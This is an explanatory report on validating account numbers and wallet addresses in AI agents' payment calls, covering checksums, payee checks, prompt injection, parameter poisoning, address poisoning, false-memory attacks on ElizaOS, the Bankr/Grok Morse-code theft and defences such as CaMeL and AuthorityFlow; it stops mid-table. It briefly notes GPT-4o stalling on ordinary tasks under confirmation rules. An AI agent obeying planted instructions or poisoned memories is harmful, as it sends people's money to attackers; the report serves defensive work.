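Changing one digit adds or subtracts between 1 and 9 times a power of ten. Since 97 is prime, that amount is never a multiple of 97, so the remainder always changes and the check catches every single-digit error. For a similar reason, it catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits. Larger errors can leave the remainder unchanged. A random replacement passes about 1 time in 97, because there are 97 possible remainders.

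The checksum also catches a mix-up between Halden's two nearly identical account numbers. If the model starts writing the current account's number but finishes with the last two digits of the closed account's number, the remainder is 49 and the payment stops.

### Checksums in wallet addresses

Ethereum addresses originally had no checksum. *Retrofitting error detection* (2025) explains that one could be added because the hexadecimal letters a to f could be capital or small. *ERC-55* (Buterin and Van de Sande, 2016) sets out the method, which is usually called EIP-55. Software computes a hash of the lower-case address, then capitalizes each letter in the address if the hash digit in the same position is 8 or higher. The digits 0 to 9 have no case, so they carry none of the checksum.

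An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal characters, of which 15 are letters on average. Buterin and Van de Sande put the chance that a mistyped address passes the check at 0.0247%, or about 1 in 4,000. A short calculation gives the same figure. At each position, a random character is a digit with probability 10/16 and passes automatically. It is a letter with probability 6/16 and has the right case half the time. The chance of passing at one position is 13/16, and (13/16)^40 is 0.000247. This is an average, and an address with few letters has much weaker protection. Bitcoin's older addresses use a four-byte checksum, which a random string passes about once in 4.3 billion tries.

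Programmers often convert Ethereum addresses to lower case to make them easier to compare. The address still works, but it loses its checksum. According to the documentation of gleeth, an Ethereum software library, its validity check accepts addresses entirely in lower case or entirely in capitals without a checksum. A harness that relies on this check would accept a miscopied lower-case address every time. Restoring the capitals afterwards doesn't help, because the software would calculate a correct checksum for the wrong address. The harness should keep the mixed-case original and require every address in a tool call to match its EIP-55 form exactly.

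EIP-55 also doesn't show which network an address came from. *ERC-1191* (Rizzo, 2018) proposes including the network's number in the checksum calculation, so that a wallet could warn a user about to send real funds to a test-network address. The proposal is still listed as in last call for comments, though the deadline passed in November 2019.

Bitcoin's newer addresses have a stronger checksum. *BIP 173* (Wuille and Maxwell, 2017) defines a format called bech32, in which the last six characters are the checksum. The checksum always detects errors that change up to four characters, and it misses fewer than 1 in a billion larger errors. Two valid bech32 addresses of the same length and type therefore differ in at least five characters. Converting an address to lower case does no harm, because the checksum doesn't depend on capitals and the format forbids mixing upper and lower case.

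The guarantee covers replaced characters but not inserted or missing ones. *BIP 350* (Wuille, 2020) describes a flaw in bech32. If an address ends in p, the checksum still passes after any number of q's are added or removed just before the p. The first kind of address to use bech32 is safe if the harness also checks the length, which is always 42 or 62 characters. Later kinds use bech32m, which fixes the flaw by changing one constant in the checksum calculation. The flaw matters for language models because they sometimes write too few or too many characters when they copy a run of repeated ones.

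Wuille and Maxwell also advise against software that corrects a faulty address automatically. The corrected address may be valid but wrong, and money sent to it would be lost for good. At most, the software should show the user where the error might be. The same advice applies to a model that tries to repair a rejected IBAN. Each random guess has a 1 in 97 chance of passing the check, so the chance that at least one of ten guesses passes is about 10%. A model that can run code could calculate new check digits that make the wrong number pass.

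Random UUIDs and file hashes have no checksum, but if the harness has the file, it can recompute its hash and compare the two.

### Why a checksum does not stop an attacker

The rules for checksums are public, and the systems that issue identifiers apply them for everyone. A criminal who opens a bank account gets an IBAN with correct check digits, and wallet software displays the criminal's address with the correct checksum capitalization. If a fake Halden invoice lists that bank account for payment, its number passes the format and checksum tests. The lookalike addresses that attackers plant in transaction histories pass them too.

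Substituted records pass the checksum for the same reason. All three numbers in the Halden reference table leave a remainder of 1, including the numbers for the closed account and for Halden Packaging. A "checksum valid" log entry means only that the string is probably undamaged, so it gives a person approving payments no evidence about the recipient.

### Whether the identifier exists

An existence check looks up the identifier in the system that issued it. How many wrong identifiers it catches depends on density, the share of possible identifiers in use.

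If a banking system has 10 billion possible account numbers and 100 million of them are live, a random wrong number has a 1 in 100 chance of belonging to a real customer. Adding two IBAN check digits to every number lowers the chance to about 1 in 9,700, because a random wrong string must then match a live account and have valid check digits.

UUIDs have no checksum, but the look-up makes up for this. There are about 5 × 10^36 possible random UUIDs, so in a database with a billion records, the chance that a random wrong UUID matches a record is about 2 in 10^28.

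However, real errors are not random, and average density understates the risk when an institution numbers its accounts in sequence. A checksum is most useful for these account numbers because it catches every single-digit error, no matter how many numbers in the range are in use.

A look-up adds a query and some delay, and the developer has to decide what happens when the look-up fails. For a payment, a timeout should stop the call. An empty result should also raise an error. That would have stopped the factory agent that took an empty result as proof of perfect quality. The query should return the record's type and status as well, because Halden's closed account is still in the database and would pass a check for existence alone.

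For some identifiers, a look-up reveals little. A company can search its own supplier list, but it usually can't ask another bank whether an account is live. Any well-formed Ethereum address can receive money, whether or not anyone holds the key to it. A transaction history shows that an address has been used, but an attacker can create that history with a few small transfers. An honest supplier's new address won't have any history.

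An existence check can't detect when one real record's identifier has been swapped for another's, because both records exist. To detect the swap, the harness has to know which record the payment is meant for.

### Exact match with the source record

When the supplier database returns Halden's record, the harness stores the account number with Halden's supplier ID. Before the payment runs, the harness looks up the number stored under the invoice's supplier ID and compares it with the number in the payment call, ignoring spaces. The harness stops the payment if any digit differs, which catches every miscopied or invented number.

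The check catches a swap only if the harness compares the right pair. A looser test for whether the number appears anywhere in the tools' output would accept Halden Packaging's number, as well as any number that an attacker put in the email. The check will also miss the swap if the model picks the supplier ID and confuses the two companies, because the wrong ID will match the wrong account. It is safer for code to choose the ID from the invoice's tax number.

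Account numbers must stay as text. If a program reads Halden's 26-digit account number as an ordinary floating-point number, it rounds it to a multiple of about 17 billion, so the correct number and one ending in 08 instead of 17 would almost certainly count as equal. Letter case needs a separate rule for each type of identifier. A harness can ignore case when it compares two UUIDs or two Ethereum addresses, but in Bitcoin's older addresses, uppercase and lowercase letters are different characters.

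With handles, the comparison should always succeed, but it is still worth running in case other software has changed the argument. The check takes negligible computing power, but the company needs a trustworthy record to compare with, and none exists for a new supplier. If someone has already edited Halden's record, the harness will compare the false number with itself and find a match. Provenance rules determine whether a source may set the value at all.

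### Whether the name matches the account

A payee-name check relies on the account holder's name as recorded by the recipient's bank, which the company does not control. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the steps. The payer enters a name and an account number, the payer's bank queries the recipient's bank, and that bank replies that the name matches, closely matches, does not match, or could not be verified. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, calls the last result "other". An unattended agent should continue only after a match. A person should review a close match, because the difference may be a harmless abbreviation or the account may belong to a different company.

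The UK's version is called Confirmation of Payee. Legal 500's *Global Payment Matters* (2026) reports that the Payment Systems Regulator recently removed the scheme's expiry date.

*Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) makes the check compulsory for euro transfers in the EU. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer it since 9 October 2025, and those in other member states must do so by 9 July 2027. It is free, and the bank must run it before the payer authorises the transfer. The bank can match a company's tax number instead of its name if the payment channel supports this. That would suit an agent well, since tax numbers have no abbreviations or spelling variants.

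The Halden payment falls outside these rules because it is in złoty. A new Payment Services Regulation would extend the check to all credit transfers within the EU. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) notes that it would cover other account identifiers as well as IBANs. The EU's member governments adopted their position in October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic committee has since backed the text. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the full Parliament's vote. If the EU publishes the law in early 2027, the wider name check would start to apply between about May and July 2029.

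Even where the check applies, it only produces a warning, because under the European Union regulation it must not prevent the payer from authorising the transfer. A harness that ignores the bank's reply gets no benefit from the check. Businesses that submit payments in batches can also opt out, so a developer should find out whether the company has. A bank that ran the check correctly is not liable for a transfer to the wrong account, so a company whose agent ignored the warning may have no claim to a refund.

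The result also depends on where the name came from. Suppose a fraudster opens an account for a company called Halden Paper Services and emails an invoice with that name and account number. If the agent copies both from the email, they match. If the harness takes the name from the supplier's record instead, the bank should report a close match or no match, and the payment stops. The record can also produce a match if someone has changed both its account number and its name.

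People often authorise fraudulent transfers themselves. In The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), a payments consultant estimates that this kind of fraud makes up around 70% of fraud volume in credit transfers. Payers who believe the fraudster may dismiss the warning, or the fraudster may have already told them to expect an unfamiliar name.

Coverage is uneven outside these schemes. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) reports that checks on cross-border payments still depend on systems built country by country. Wallet addresses generally have no equivalent check because no bank holds the owner's name.

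### Which check catches which error

In this table, a swapped record is another real record that the model used by mistake, and a false source record is one that someone has deliberately changed.

| Check | Altered string | Swapped record | Attacker's valid address | False source record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and characters | Wrong length or forbidden characters only | No | No | No |
| Checksum | Usually, but never for random UUIDs | No | No | No |
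| Existence | Almost always for random UUIDs, less often where identifiers are dense | No | No | No |
| Exact match with the source record | Yes | Yes, if the harness compares with the right record | Yes, if the attacker did not supply the record | No |
| Payee name | Usually, where the service exists | Only if the account has a different owner from the one named | Usually, if the name comes from a trusted record | Only if the recorded name is still correct and the new account has a different owner |

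## Wrong values planted in what the agent reads

A harness that checks every value against a trusted source can still pay the wrong account if an attacker has planted a false account number in that source. The attacker can plant the number in anything the agent reads, including an email, a supplier record, a payment history, a tool's output or the agent's own memory.

### Injected commands and parameter poisoning

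Suppose a stranger sends the company an email with a hidden instruction for the agent to pay 18,400 złoty to the stranger's account. This is a plain case of prompt injection. Nobody at the company wanted the payment, and no order, delivery or supplier record matches it.

Now suppose Halden really has delivered some paper, but a fraudster who has broken into its mailbox sends the genuine invoice with a different account number. The company owes the money, and the agent calls the right tool with the correct supplier and amount but the wrong account number. This is parameter poisoning, an attack that keeps the intended tool call but changes one of its arguments.

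Defences that look for commands in what the agent reads can catch the stranger's email but not the altered invoice, because an invoice is supposed to contain an account number and the model is supposed to use it. A reviewer who compares the payment with the company's orders will find that they match. The company may discover the fraud only when Halden asks why it hasn't been paid.

An attacker can also use an injected instruction to get the agent to put a wrong value in a parameter. In the email, the attacker might claim that Halden has changed banks and that the number in the database is out of date. Such a message is hard to filter out because honest suppliers send the same one when they change banks.

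### How a planted number gets into the supplier record

The second version of the Halden pipeline would stop the altered invoice, because its payment tool rejects account numbers that came from an email. This protection doesn't cover a new supplier, whose account number has to come from outside the company's records.

The exact-match check also misses a false account number if the agent is allowed to edit supplier records. For example, an attacker emails the agent that Halden, a supplier, has a new account, and the agent updates the database. The next day, the agent looks up Halden and gets the false number, which the harness labels as Halden's current account. The check then passes, and each of the two jobs looks normal in the logs.

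An agent that reads outside email should not have permission to change payment details. It can instead prepare a request for a person, who phones the supplier on a number already on file to confirm the change.

### False tool outputs, tool descriptions and directories

Developers tend to trust a lookup tool more than an email, but the tool's output is only as reliable as the people who run it and the data behind it. Someone who breaks into an outside supplier database could change only one supplier's account number, so a few test lookups would probably find nothing wrong. The harness needs a second source that the attacker doesn't control. For Halden, it could compare the number with the one that the company's own ledger shows for the last payment.

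An attacker can also plant a wrong value in a tool's description, the text that explains what the tool does and how to call it. The harness typically includes the descriptions of all available tools in the context, so a description can influence a payment even if the model never calls that tool. For example, an attacker could publish a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to send all supplier payments through a particular account. The description may also be harmless when the developer installs the tool but change later, if the harness downloads it again from the tool's server. A harness can guard against this by storing a hash of the approved description and refusing any other version until someone has read it.

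Agents that buy services from other agents may find payees in a directory that lists each agent's name, description and wallet address. If the directory doesn't verify that the name and address belong together, a fraudster can register as Halden Paper with their own wallet. Requiring a signature from the wallet's private key doesn't prevent this, because the fraudster controls that wallet and can sign. The company needs evidence that Halden controls the wallet, such as confirmation from a contact it already knows. A directory entry can also change after the first payment, so the harness should compare the address with the one the company approved.

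### How address poisoning works

In address poisoning, an attacker plants a false value in a payment history. Payments on blockchains such as Ethereum are public, and anyone can send a payment to any address, so strangers can add entries to a company's history without breaking into anything.

Suppose Halden also accepts USDT, a digital currency that tracks the dollar. Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, describe what an attacker would do:

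1. The attacker's software watches the blockchain and sees the company pay Halden's wallet.
2. It generates a lookalike, an address with the same first and last characters as Halden's.
3. It creates a transaction between the company and the lookalike, usually within 20 minutes of the real payment.
4. The next time someone at the company pays Halden, they may copy the lookalike from the history. Many wallets show only the first and last few characters of an address, so the two entries look the same.

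The attacker has to generate random private keys until one produces a suitable address, because software computes each address from a key by a process that nobody can practically reverse. Matching the first four and last four characters takes about 16^8, or 4.3 billion, tries on average. Tsuchiya and colleagues generated about 516 million addresses a second on a server with one graphics processor (GPU), which would produce a match in about eight seconds. The server's ordinary processor would need about two and a half hours.

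Searching for many lookalike addresses at once takes less computation per match. If an attacker wants to match *d* characters of any one of *r* target addresses, the expected number of tries is about 16^*d* / *r*. With a million targets, one GPU could match 14 characters of some target address about every two minutes and twenty seconds. Several large groups of attackers reached 14 matching characters. One group reached 20, which Tsuchiya and colleagues estimate would take one GPU about 27,000 days. They conclude that this group probably used many GPUs.

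Attackers get the lookalike into the history in three ways:

| Method | What the attacker does | What appears in the victim's history |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny transfer | Sends a very small amount of real currency from the lookalike | A small incoming payment |
| Zero-value transfer | Records a payment of zero from the victim to the lookalike | An outgoing payment of nothing |
| Counterfeit transfer | Issues a fake currency and records a payment in it from the victim to the lookalike | An outgoing payment, often for the same amount as the real one |

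The last two methods record outgoing payments that the victim never made. A zero-value transfer works because the programs behind many popular currencies let anyone record a payment between any two addresses if the amount is zero. With a counterfeit currency, the attacker writes the program and so decides what it records. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identified 55,064 fake currencies, of which 13,196 imitated USDT.

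### What address poisoning has cost

Tsuchiya and colleagues searched the Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain blockchains for attacks between July 2022 and June 2024. They found 270 million attempts against 17 million addresses. Victims sent at least $83.8 million to lookalike addresses in 6,633 payments. The true total is higher because the search covered only a few currencies that track the dollar.

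On Ethereum, about 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeded. Each attempt costs about a dollar, so attackers spent roughly $10,000 per success and received about $46,000 on average. Half of the successful attacks brought in less than about $2,200, so attackers depend on a few very large payments. They also targeted addresses that held more money than those of typical users, and made the most attempts on the most active addresses.

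One of the largest losses happened in May 2024. According to Dau and colleagues, the victim first sent 0.05 ether, Ethereum's own currency, to the intended address, possibly as a test. A few minutes later, a lookalike address with the same first four and last six characters appeared in the victim's transaction history. About an hour after that, the victim sent the lookalike 1,155 wrapped bitcoin, a version of bitcoin used on Ethereum, worth about $70 million. A test payment is useful only if the main payment goes to exactly the same address. If the payer copies the address from the history again, they may copy a fake that an attacker planted in response to the test.

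Later losses include about $50 million in December 2025 and about $12 million in January 2026.

Estimates of the total vary with the period, the currencies and the rules for counting an attack. Dau and colleagues found 4,209 payments to lookalike addresses on Ethereum between November 2022 and May 2025, worth about $166 million. *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* gives a potential loss of up to $144 million, of which it confirmed about $90 million. *Address Poisoning*, by Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks, reports 65.4 million poisoning transactions since January 2025 and about 316,000 payments by victims. That success rate, about 1 in 200, is roughly 50 times the rate Tsuchiya and colleagues found on Ethereum, so the number of payments by victims needs independent confirmation.

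### Agents that read payment histories

An agent normally receives all 40 characters of an address, not the shortened version a person sees in a wallet. A developer can reintroduce the weakness of shortened addresses by using them in handle descriptions. Halden's real address and the lookalike would then have different handles but identical descriptions.

Even with full addresses, the agent has to decide which one is Halden's. Suppose a bookkeeper asks it to pay Halden's usual wallet, and it fetches the company's recent payments, which list addresses but no names. The newest entry that resembles a payment to Halden may be a counterfeit transfer for the same amount, and a model that picks the most recent match would then pay the attacker.

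A lookalike is also deliberately made to resemble the real address, so a model that starts to copy Halden's address could finish with the attacker's. This is a prediction based on how models copy. The blockchain studies can't show how often it happens, because they count payments to lookalikes and the blockchain doesn't record whether a person or an agent chose the address. Handles prevent this copying error, but an agent could still choose the wrong one of the two addresses.

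Code can remove planted entries before the model sees the history. The harness should keep only payments that the company sent, for an amount above zero, in a currency on the company's approved list. This rule excludes tiny transfers because they are incoming, zero-value transfers because of their amount, and counterfeit transfers because of their currency. It would also exclude all eleven types of poisoning transfer that Dau and colleagues identify. The harness has to identify each currency by the address of the program that issues it, because a counterfeit can use the same name as the original.

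The filter stops working after one successful attack, because the history then contains a real payment to the lookalike address. Tsuchiya and colleagues describe a victim who sent attackers $1.999 million and then $2 million within ten blocks, or about two minutes on Ethereum. An agent that treated past payments as proof of a good address would repeat the mistake.

An agent that reads other accounts' histories needs the same filter. Dau and colleagues found a victim who lost 28.99 ether to a lookalike address that the attacker had planted in the history of another address that had paid the same recipient. The attacker had never used the lookalike to target the victim's own address. It is safer to take an address from the supplier's record and use histories only to check it.

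### False memories in crypto agents

Some agents have a memory, a store of notes or past conversations that the harness adds to the context in later sessions. An attacker who plants a false payment instruction there can affect a payment weeks later, when the message that carried it is no longer in the context.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) demonstrated this attack on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, in separate modules that carry out the payments, but the model decides when and whom to pay. This protects the keys from theft but doesn't stop the model from choosing an attacker's address.

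The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, began with ordinary prompt injection. They connected an agent to an account on X and to a wallet, then posted a reply that asked for a small transfer. The agent sent 0.001 ether, first on a test network and then on the real one. The researchers stopped this attack by marking all text from outside as data and telling the model not to follow any instructions in it.

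But the defence failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. ElizaOS kept conversations from all users and platforms in one database and gave them to the model as background. With a similar payment in its history, the model treated the attacker's request as normal.

The researchers then planted a false memory. They sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service. It contained an invented earlier conversation, in the format ElizaOS used for memory, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question, but ElizaOS stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address. This was parameter poisoning through memory, because the user had requested the payment and only the recipient was wrong. In another test, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly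 into an agent's database, and the agent redirected a transfer on a test network.

#### How often the attacks worked

To measure the risk, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated tasks such as transferring currency, placing trades and voting on proposals. The main part has 564 attacks and 135 multi-step tasks. Some attacks change an argument of the requested action, while others add another action or replace the requested one. For the prompt-injection tests, the researchers put the attacker's text in a tool's output. For the memory tests, they put the same core text among the agent's retrieved memories.

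The study tested four models with three sets of standing instructions. The default set had no special warnings, the security set warned about harmful instructions in memory and tool outputs, and the confirmation set required the user's approval before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. The table combines results across all multi-step tasks for the strongest model and for GPT-4o.

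| Model and instructions | Successful prompt injections | Successful memory attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | 2% | 75% | 126 of 135 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, security | 1% | 51% | 126 of 135 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | 1% | 40% | 101 of 135 |
| GPT-4o, default | 74% | 94% | 122 of 135 |
| GPT-4o, security | 29% | 77% | 122 of 135 |
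| GPT-4o, confirmation | 5% | 48% | 25 of 135 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted nearly all the prompt injections but followed 55.1% of the false memories, averaged over the three sets of instructions. Patlan and colleagues attribute the gap to models' trust in their own history. An agent that would treat a demand in a web page as suspicious treats the same text in its memories as something it has already agreed with the user.

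The success rates for memory attacks apply when the attacker has already planted the text and the harness retrieves it at the right moment. An attacker who must first get a message into storage will succeed less often. The models tested are also old by now. The stronger ones resisted both attacks better, so current models may well do better still, but the study can't show by how much.

#### Confirmation and fine-tuning

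The confirmation instructions reduced the success of memory attacks in most settings. But with them, GPT-4o completed only 25 of its 135 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it often stopped to ask for approval that never came.

In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, the university's own account, d'Oleire Uquillas writes that asking for confirmation didn't help much because the agent still offered the attacker's address as the "default". The study's figures show a larger benefit, but the default is a real problem because a user who sees a payment they requested, with the right amount and an unfamiliar 40-character address, has little reason to refuse. Confirmation screens help against parameter poisoning only if the user can compare the address with a trusted one.

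Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, gave the best result. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. The success rate of memory attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still completed 87.1% of ordinary tasks.

Two of the 121 attacks in this test succeeded, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Each task took a single step, and the attacks were of the same general kind as those in the training data, so the result may not hold for longer tasks or new kinds of attack. A company that rents a model through a provider may also be unable to fine-tune it.

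A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping account numbers out of memory. The Halden agent could remember that the company pays Halden at the end of each month and store Halden's supplier ID, then look up the account number for every payment. The payment tool should accept only numbers from that lookup, so a false memory about Halden's bank would not change where the money goes. Each user also needs a separate memory. In ElizaOS, a stranger on Discord could redirect another user's payment because everyone shared the same memory.

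### The Bankr losses

Bankr is a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary messages to an AI agent, including public posts on X. It had two reported losses in 2026, and only one has a reasonably clear cause.

In the earlier case, an attacker took about $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok decoded it and published the result, an instruction for Bankr's agent to transfer funds. Bankr's agent treated Grok's public reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB to the attacker.

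Bankr had previously blocked commands in Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the block was missing from the latest version of its agent. Bankr restored it after the theft, and its developer said 80% of the funds had been returned. The attack used an injected command, since nobody had wanted to make the payment. It worked because Bankr's agent accepted another agent's output as an instruction without checking the text's source.

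On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to repay all losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that three wallets linked to the attacker held $440,000, but that nobody had confirmed the total loss.

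The cause is disputed. Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankr's agent. However, his post, which The Merkle reproduces, takes this explanation from a reply by Bankr's bot. That reply is weak evidence, because a chatbot may invent a plausible account of a breach. The Merkle also describes hidden commands in Morse code, but these may belong to the earlier theft.

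One of the victims, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. According to Bitcoinist, this suggests that the attacker obtained the private keys some other way. Bankr told users to check their devices for malware. If the attacker did steal the keys, filtering what the agent reads would not have prevented the loss.

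## Checking whether the source may set the value

The account number on the fraudster's altered invoice is valid, and the model can copy it without error. The payment is still wrong, because an invoice is allowed to set the amount owed but not to replace the account number in the supplier record. Before each payment, the harness should therefore check whether the source of each argument is allowed to set that argument for this task.

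Authority depends on the argument as well as the source. For the Halden payment, the company might set these rules:

| Argument | Source that may set it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's account | The account field in Halden's record | Staff confirm every change to this field by phone |
| Amount | The invoice, up to the value of the order | The company learns the exact amount from the invoice |
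| Payment reference | The invoice | A wrong reference causes confusion but doesn't redirect the money |

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose similar rules for agents in general. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named code repository. The PDFs may determine what goes into the spreadsheets, but not which repository receives the report. This rule prevents hidden text in a PDF from directing the report to an attacker's repository, and also prevents the agent from mistakenly using a table heading as the repository's name.

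Zheng and colleagues' checker distinguishes four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool definitions, and what the agent finds while working, such as tool results. When they removed this distinction, the checker accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 recorded events that it should have refused. They haven't yet measured how often complete attacks succeed against the checker.

### When the user chooses the untrusted source

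The rules are harder to apply if the bookkeeper tells the agent to pay Halden at the account stated in the email, because the bookkeeper has then authorized using the email to set the recipient. Allowing the payment sends the money to whoever wrote the email, but blocking it overrides a bookkeeper who may have a good reason for the request. The harness can establish that the account number came from the email and that the bookkeeper chose that source, but neither fact shows that the account belongs to Halden.

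Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran into this problem when they tested an agent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues think no defence that tracks where data came from can prevent this.

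The company can settle such cases in advance with a rule that a single request can't override. The bookkeeper's message could start the process of adding a new account, but the company wouldn't pay until after the usual phone call to Halden.

### A list of approved recipients

An allowlist is a list of approved values outside which the harness refuses to act. It is the simplest of the three methods described here:

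1. A person approves each supplier's account without involving the agent.
2. The harness stores the approved accounts where the agent can't edit them.
3. Before each payment, ordinary code compares the recipient with the list and refuses any account that isn't on it.

This stops a payment to the fraudster's account, however persuasive the invoice is. But checking a value against a list doesn't reveal which source selected it. If the company also buys from Halden Packaging, a dishonest employee there could send an email that diverts Halden Paper's payment to Halden Packaging's account, which is also on the list. The harness can prevent this by allowing only one account for each payment, which amounts to the exact-match check against the supplier's record.

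An allowlist of tools protects much less than an allowlist of recipients. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, which had the network command `ping` on its allowlist and so let its agent ping any address without a person's approval. A hidden instruction in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and send them out as part of the address it pinged.

A list can also be too narrow. Progent, a system that has a model write rules for each task, often permits only the argument values that the model expected. In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) compared Progent with their own system on the AgentDojo benchmark. When there was no attack, a GPT-4o agent completed 68.04% of the tasks with Progent and 78.35% with AgentCap.

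AgentCap accepts a recipient that nobody predicted, as long as it comes from a trusted source. The developer marks arguments such as the recipient as protected and labels the fields in each tool's output as trusted or untrusted. AgentCap records which values came from each source and refuses a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted fields. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. Suresh and Gao ran each test once and wrote the rules themselves from the benchmark's task descriptions.

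Some of the remaining attacks used arguments the rules didn't protect or fields the rules didn't label. A developer therefore has to review every field, including free-text notes inside an otherwise trusted record.

### Tracking values through a program

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tracks where each value came from as a program carries it between tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it extends his earlier two-model design. In that design, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that can't call tools.

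Splitting the work in this way doesn't prevent parameter poisoning. If the quarantined model extracts the account number from the altered invoice, the privileged model will pass it to the bank without ever seeing it. CaMeL therefore adds a check on the data:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model to extract it.
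3. The interpreter records which variables each value came from. Anything derived from an email counts as untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the security rules to the sources of the arguments. It can run the call, block it or ask the user.

For the Halden payment, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_email("Halden Paper invoice")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email)
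record = find_supplier("Halden Paper")
pay(recipient=record.account, amount=amount)
```

The privileged model wrote this program before anything read the email, so no text in the email can change where `recipient` comes from. If the program had taken the recipient from the email, the interpreter would have traced it back to `email` and stopped the payment. The program also passes the account number along unchanged, so neither model has to copy it. The quarantined model still extracts the amount and can get it wrong, so the amount needs a limit.

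This protection depends on an interpreter that correctly tracks the source of every value. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a text string, CaMeL's interpreter treated the resulting string as trusted. A program that built a recipient from "PL" and the digits in an email might therefore pass the check. CaMeL also reuses error messages when it retries after a failure, without recording that they may contain untrusted text. It censors those messages, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues built a language and verified its tracking rules with a machine-checked proof, which rules out this type of flaw in their interpreter.

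### Tracing each argument to its evidence

CaMeL needs a plan before it reads any untrusted text. AuthorityFlow instead lets the agent work normally and checks each tool call just before it runs. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, define authority as a relation between a source *r*, a fact *f* and a task *T*. The value of A_*T*(*r*, *f*) is 1 if the source may support that fact in that task, and 0 otherwise. The check has four steps:

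1. **Divide the tool outputs.** AuthorityFlow splits them into source spans, which are pieces of text with the same origin and the same people able to change them. In Halden's record, the account field and a free-text notes field would be separate spans. AuthorityFlow gives each span high, low or unknown authority, and text that claims to be official gains nothing by it.
2. **Fix the authority.** It uses the user's request and the tools' descriptions to decide which spans may support which facts. It freezes these decisions before it examines the agent's arguments, so a later message can't change them.
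3. **Trace the argument.** It lists the facts that the argument depends on and finds the evidence for each. The recipient in the Halden payment depends on two facts: the invoice is from Halden Paper, and Halden Paper's current account ends in 4417.
4. **Verify each fact.** The evidence must establish the fact, which Wang and colleagues call semantic support. Every span in the evidence must also have authority over that fact. If any fact fails either test, the call doesn't run.

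The altered invoice passes the test for semantic support because it gives the fraudster's account number as Halden's, but it fails the test for authority because an invoice isn't allowed to set the account number. If the model chose Halden's closed account by mistake, the number would come from a source with authority, but the record wouldn't support it as the current account. Halden Packaging's number should also fail the test for semantic support, because its record describes a different company.

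AuthorityFlow uses an auxiliary model to make these judgements, whereas an allowlist and CaMeL's interpreter apply their rules in ordinary code. The model makes AuthorityFlow more flexible, but it can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to mislead it.

### What the FactAuthBench tests found

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published results from FactAuthBench, a benchmark they built to measure parameter poisoning. It extends AgentDojo with 144 pairs of cases involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Both cases in a pair have the same user request, but only one contains text from an attacker. The attacker can change material such as emails, reviews and transaction notes, but not the user's request, the tools or protected records. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out a tool call containing the attacker's chosen value.

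The study compares AuthorityFlow with CaMeL and six other defences. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and Spotlighting marks that text so the model can recognise it. IPIGuard plans the sequence of tool calls in advance. DRIFT also plans the calls, limits their arguments and checks for deviations. MELON and AttriGuard rerun the agent under altered conditions to check whether outside text caused a tool call.

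| Defence | Attacks that succeeded: Qwen3.6-27B | Attacks that succeeded: GPT-4o | Clean tasks completed: Qwen3.6-27B | Clean tasks completed: GPT-4o | Tasks completed under attack: Qwen3.6-27B | Tasks completed under attack: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
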